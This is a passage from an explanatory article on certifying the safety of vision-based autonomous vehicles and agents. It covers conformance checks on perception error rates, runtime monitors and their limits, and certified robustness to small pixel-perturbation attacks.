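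The bound p holds for any environment whose error rates lie inside the intervals. To find out whether the new environment's rates do, Peper and colleagues collect new runs with known true states. For each state, they start from a uniform prior over the possible error rates and update it with the new counts. In their example, 28 readings fall into four of 11 error bins, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. The prior adds one to every bin, so the expected rate for the fullest bin is 12/39, or 0.31. They draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution, and the state's conformance score is the share of these sets that lie inside the intervals.

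The taxiing network that did badly in the dark would score zero there. Its bright images give an interval of about 3 to 6% for the rate of mistaking one state for its neighbour. After an update with the dark images, practically every set of rates would put this error near 55%, far outside that interval. Wider intervals would admit more environments but also lower p.

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that walks to a waypoint without hitting two barriers behind it. The agent receives its true position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The verified probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from the closest starting point tested. The agent never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, so the bound is cautious. It also depends on tile size. In a separate test, it rose from 0.04 to 0.9998 when the tile width was halved from 1 unit to 0.5. The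 main results also used the smaller tiles, and the researchers do not explain why those bounds are so much lower.

To create new environments, they added a constant error to the estimates:

| Added error | Runs that succeeded | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The score separates these cases perfectly, but they are easy to separate because Peper and colleagues left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45. They could not establish whether those environments still fitted the model. A team deciding whether to deploy a vehicle in light rain would face such an intermediate case.

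The overall score is also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem needs the error rates in every state to lie inside their intervals at once, but the score is the median over the states, which can be well above zero even if almost half of them score zero. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the minimum is too sensitive to states with few new readings. If 100 states each scored 0.78 independently, the probability that all their error rates lie inside the intervals would be 0.78¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 billion. The score therefore doesn't prove safety, although the system could still be safe, since p is based on the worst rates everywhere.

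The second test used mountain car, with random noise added to the images. PRISM verified a 0.9991 probability of reaching the goal at position 0.45, but from states such as position 0.2 at top speed, which is only a few steps away. The new images had the same noise level as the training data, so this test did not involve a changed environment. More noise would have mattered, since in one example image the position error grew from 0.25 at the training level to 0.58 at five times that level, on a track 1.8 units long.

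The method also requires the true state for every new reading, so a team has to bring some way to measure the true state to each new place before the vehicle can work there without it.

### Monitoring the assumption during operation

Conditions can change after this check, so the vehicle needs a way to detect when its assumptions fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups existing monitors by what they are designed to detect. Some check that the system is within its permitted operating conditions, such as a range of weather and speeds. These would miss the ambulance that hid the stop sign on a clear day. Others detect images unlike the training data, but a network may handle an unusual image well and fail on an ordinary one. A third group tries to predict the network's mistakes, for instance from its internal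 activity or from an object that suddenly disappears.

Disagreement between several networks is a common warning sign, but it can fail. In one simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, the stop sign had an altered colour, contrast and texture. At 31.55 m, the average confidence of the five detectors fell to about 0.15, but they agreed closely, so a monitor that relied on disagreement would have raised no alarm.

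Most monitors also do not provide the information a safety proof needs. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that they typically report only whether a constraint holds, without a probability of failure, and that it may be uncertain whether the current conditions count as rain or night. The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) comes closer by using camera images to compute a lower bound on the true safety margin that holds with a chosen probability. That probability is taken over calibration and test episodes together, so the bound may fail when new weather makes the test episodes differ from the calibration episodes.

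Detecting a change in error rates takes time. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated a generic system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, and a statistical monitor raised an alarm after 55 more cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in 45% of the simulations, after an average of 490 cases. For a vehicle that makes two decisions a second, 55 cases take 27.5 seconds. The monitor also needs data on which cases were failures, which is often unavailable on a vehicle without access to the true state.

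*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a monitor should distinguish "unknown" from "holds", because detecting no violation doesn't prove that an assumption holds unless the monitor is known to detect every violation. An assumption can also fail between checks. If it can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, periodic checks cannot protect the system.

The fallback action must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Full braking is suitable because it needs no distance reading, but swerving around an obstacle is not if only the faulty camera can locate it. The vehicle in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) switches to a separate detector that uses geometry instead of a learned network, and it records the unusual scene for retraining. Even full braking works only if the alarm comes while the true gap exceeds the stopping distance. *Towards Trustworthy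 Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends setting a deadline for responding to each monitored condition. It also suggests watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often.

### Why a certificate about reward is not a certificate of safety

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that random sensor errors occur at a rate that can be used to bound the risk, but errors caused by an attacker have no such rate. A sensor that overstates the gap once in 10,000 readings will usually do so when it doesn't matter, whereas an attacker would wait until the vehicle is about to accelerate. Coverage levels and perception error rates therefore give no protection against an attack. Worst-case methods, such as a proof with the bound ε or the reachability analysis of Lin and colleagues, still work as long as the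 attack cannot push the error past the bound.

A common attack model lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed budget. Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning guaranteed either that no such change could alter the agent's action or that the total reward would stay above some level. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) argue in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* that neither guarantee establishes safety, which depends on the true state.

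The rewards in the highway simulation show why a lower bound on reward does not guarantee safety. The agent earns 0.5 per step for driving fast, 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane and −1 for reaching an unsafe state. If it drives fast in that lane for nine steps and then crashes, it earns 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. If it drives slowly and safely in the same lane for ten steps, it earns 1. A proof that the total reward stays above 4 would therefore permit the crash and exclude the safe drive. A certificate that an attack never changes the agent's action is worthless if the agent would have crashed without the attack, and too strict if the attack only makes the agent brake unnecessarily.

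Wu and colleagues, whose work appeared in its published form in 2024, train a perception network that estimates the positions of other vehicles and a separate policy that acts on those estimates. To certify a pixel budget, their algorithm works through a tree of possible runs:

1. A neural network verifier computes a box that contains every estimated state the attacker could cause at the current image.
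2. The verifier bounds the value that the policy gives to each action over that box. An action is possible unless another action's lowest value is above its highest.
3. A simulator carries out each possible action from the true state and produces the next image, and the procedure repeats.

Suppose accelerating has a value between 4.0 and 5.0, braking between 4.6 and 4.9, and changing lane between 3.0 and 4.2. The attacker might be able to make the agent accelerate or brake but cannot make it change lane, because braking always has a higher value. If no branch of the tree reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm certifies the budget and tries a larger one. The result is a lower limit on how strong an attack must be to cause a violation. This limit applies to the true state because the simulator tracks that state along every branch.

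The full tree grows exponentially, but most actions are impossible at small budgets. The algorithm explored fewer than one in 10,000 nodes for runs of 10 steps, and fewer than one in 100,000 for 15 steps. The tests covered a three-lane highway, a two-way road and a highway exit, with training against changes of one to three brightness levels out of 255. Neither ordinary training nor basic adversarial training, in which the agent practises on attacked images, produced useful certificates. The most reliable method trained the whole system against worst-case bounds and then gave the perception network a separate extra update. It combined high reward with good certified safety in all three scenarios, while the other methods' results varied.

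Each certificate covers one known starting state and at most 15 steps. It assumes that the environment is deterministic, and the agent received its own position without error. The certificate accounts for any combination of small pixel changes within the attack's budget, but not for ordinary variation in weather and lighting, because it assumes that each state produces exactly one image before the attack.

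### From a pixel change to a braking margin

A vehicle with a verified shield doesn't need the tree. If a verifier can prove how far an attack can move the estimated state from the true one, that distance serves as ε, and the braking proof completes the safety argument.

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a network that locates 23 landmarks, or keypoints, on a parked aircraft. The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, and the brightest pixel gives the location. A second program uses the aircraft's known shape to work out its position and orientation relative to the camera.

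The verifier considers every possible blend of an original image and a few altered versions of it. It computes a set that contains all the heatmaps these blends could produce. An optimizer then searches this set for a case where the keypoint errors together exceed the permitted limit. If none exists, the network is certified for all the blends. If the optimizer finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps that the network would never produce.

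The method improves on earlier work by checking the keypoints together. Suppose the errors of two keypoints must add up to between −1 and 1 pixel. Errors of +1 and −1 cancel out and are harmless, but a method that limits each keypoint separately has to reject some combinations like this. With small objects pasted beside the aircraft and the tolerance set to half its loosest value, the joint method certified 98 to 100% of the images, while the earlier method certified none.

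To turn these results into a braking margin, suppose the vehicle from the earlier example approaches the aircraft at 10 m/s with an exact speedometer. The vehicle may accelerate only if the measured gap exceeds 20.375 m + ε. Luo and Liu allow the largest position error along the third axis, which is assumed here to be the distance from the camera. The table shows how many of their 200 images they could certify when the whole image's brightness changes by up to two levels out of 255.

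| Permitted distance error ε | Images certified | Measured gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 198 | 40.375 m |
| 10 m | 198 | 30.375 m |
| 4 m | 121 | 24.375 m |
| 2 m | 7 | 22.375 m |

Certifying almost every image requires at least 10 m of extra distance, and almost no images can be certified with only 2 m. This is partly due to the detector, which met the 2 m tolerance on only 97 of the unaltered images. The verifier is also too cautious. For 86 of those 97 images, 100 random brightness changes caused no violation, but Luo and Liu could certify only seven.

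These figures can't yet be used as ε for a moving vehicle. The proof covers keypoint errors, and Luo and Liu derive the keypoint limits from the distance error using a linear approximation. The method also needs the true keypoints, which are known only for labelled images, so it can't certify a new image. At two brightness levels, one check took about 66 seconds on average, during which the vehicle would travel 660 m.

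### What the certified set of images leaves out

In this test, the brightness of every pixel changes by the same amount, two levels, which is less than 1% of the full range. The set therefore excludes images in which an attacker has brightened some pixels and darkened others, as well as images darkened by nightfall.

Luo and Liu also pasted in images of people and vehicles, which is closer to what happens at an airport. When these objects covered part of the aircraft, the share of images certified at the 20 m tolerance fell from 95% with one altered version to 52% with four. Random tests of the same sets found no violations at this tolerance. But blending images does not move the objects in them. If a person stands on the left in one image and on the right in another, the blends show two half-transparent people and never a solid person in the middle. When each altered image contains one object,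 no blend shows all the objects at full strength.

Someone who repaints a stop sign or parks in front of it is not limited in how much they change the image's pixels. With the altered sign and clear weather, the detectors' average confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance. If the software ignores detections below 0.75, the sign is missing from the estimated state, so the shield has no distance to add a margin to.
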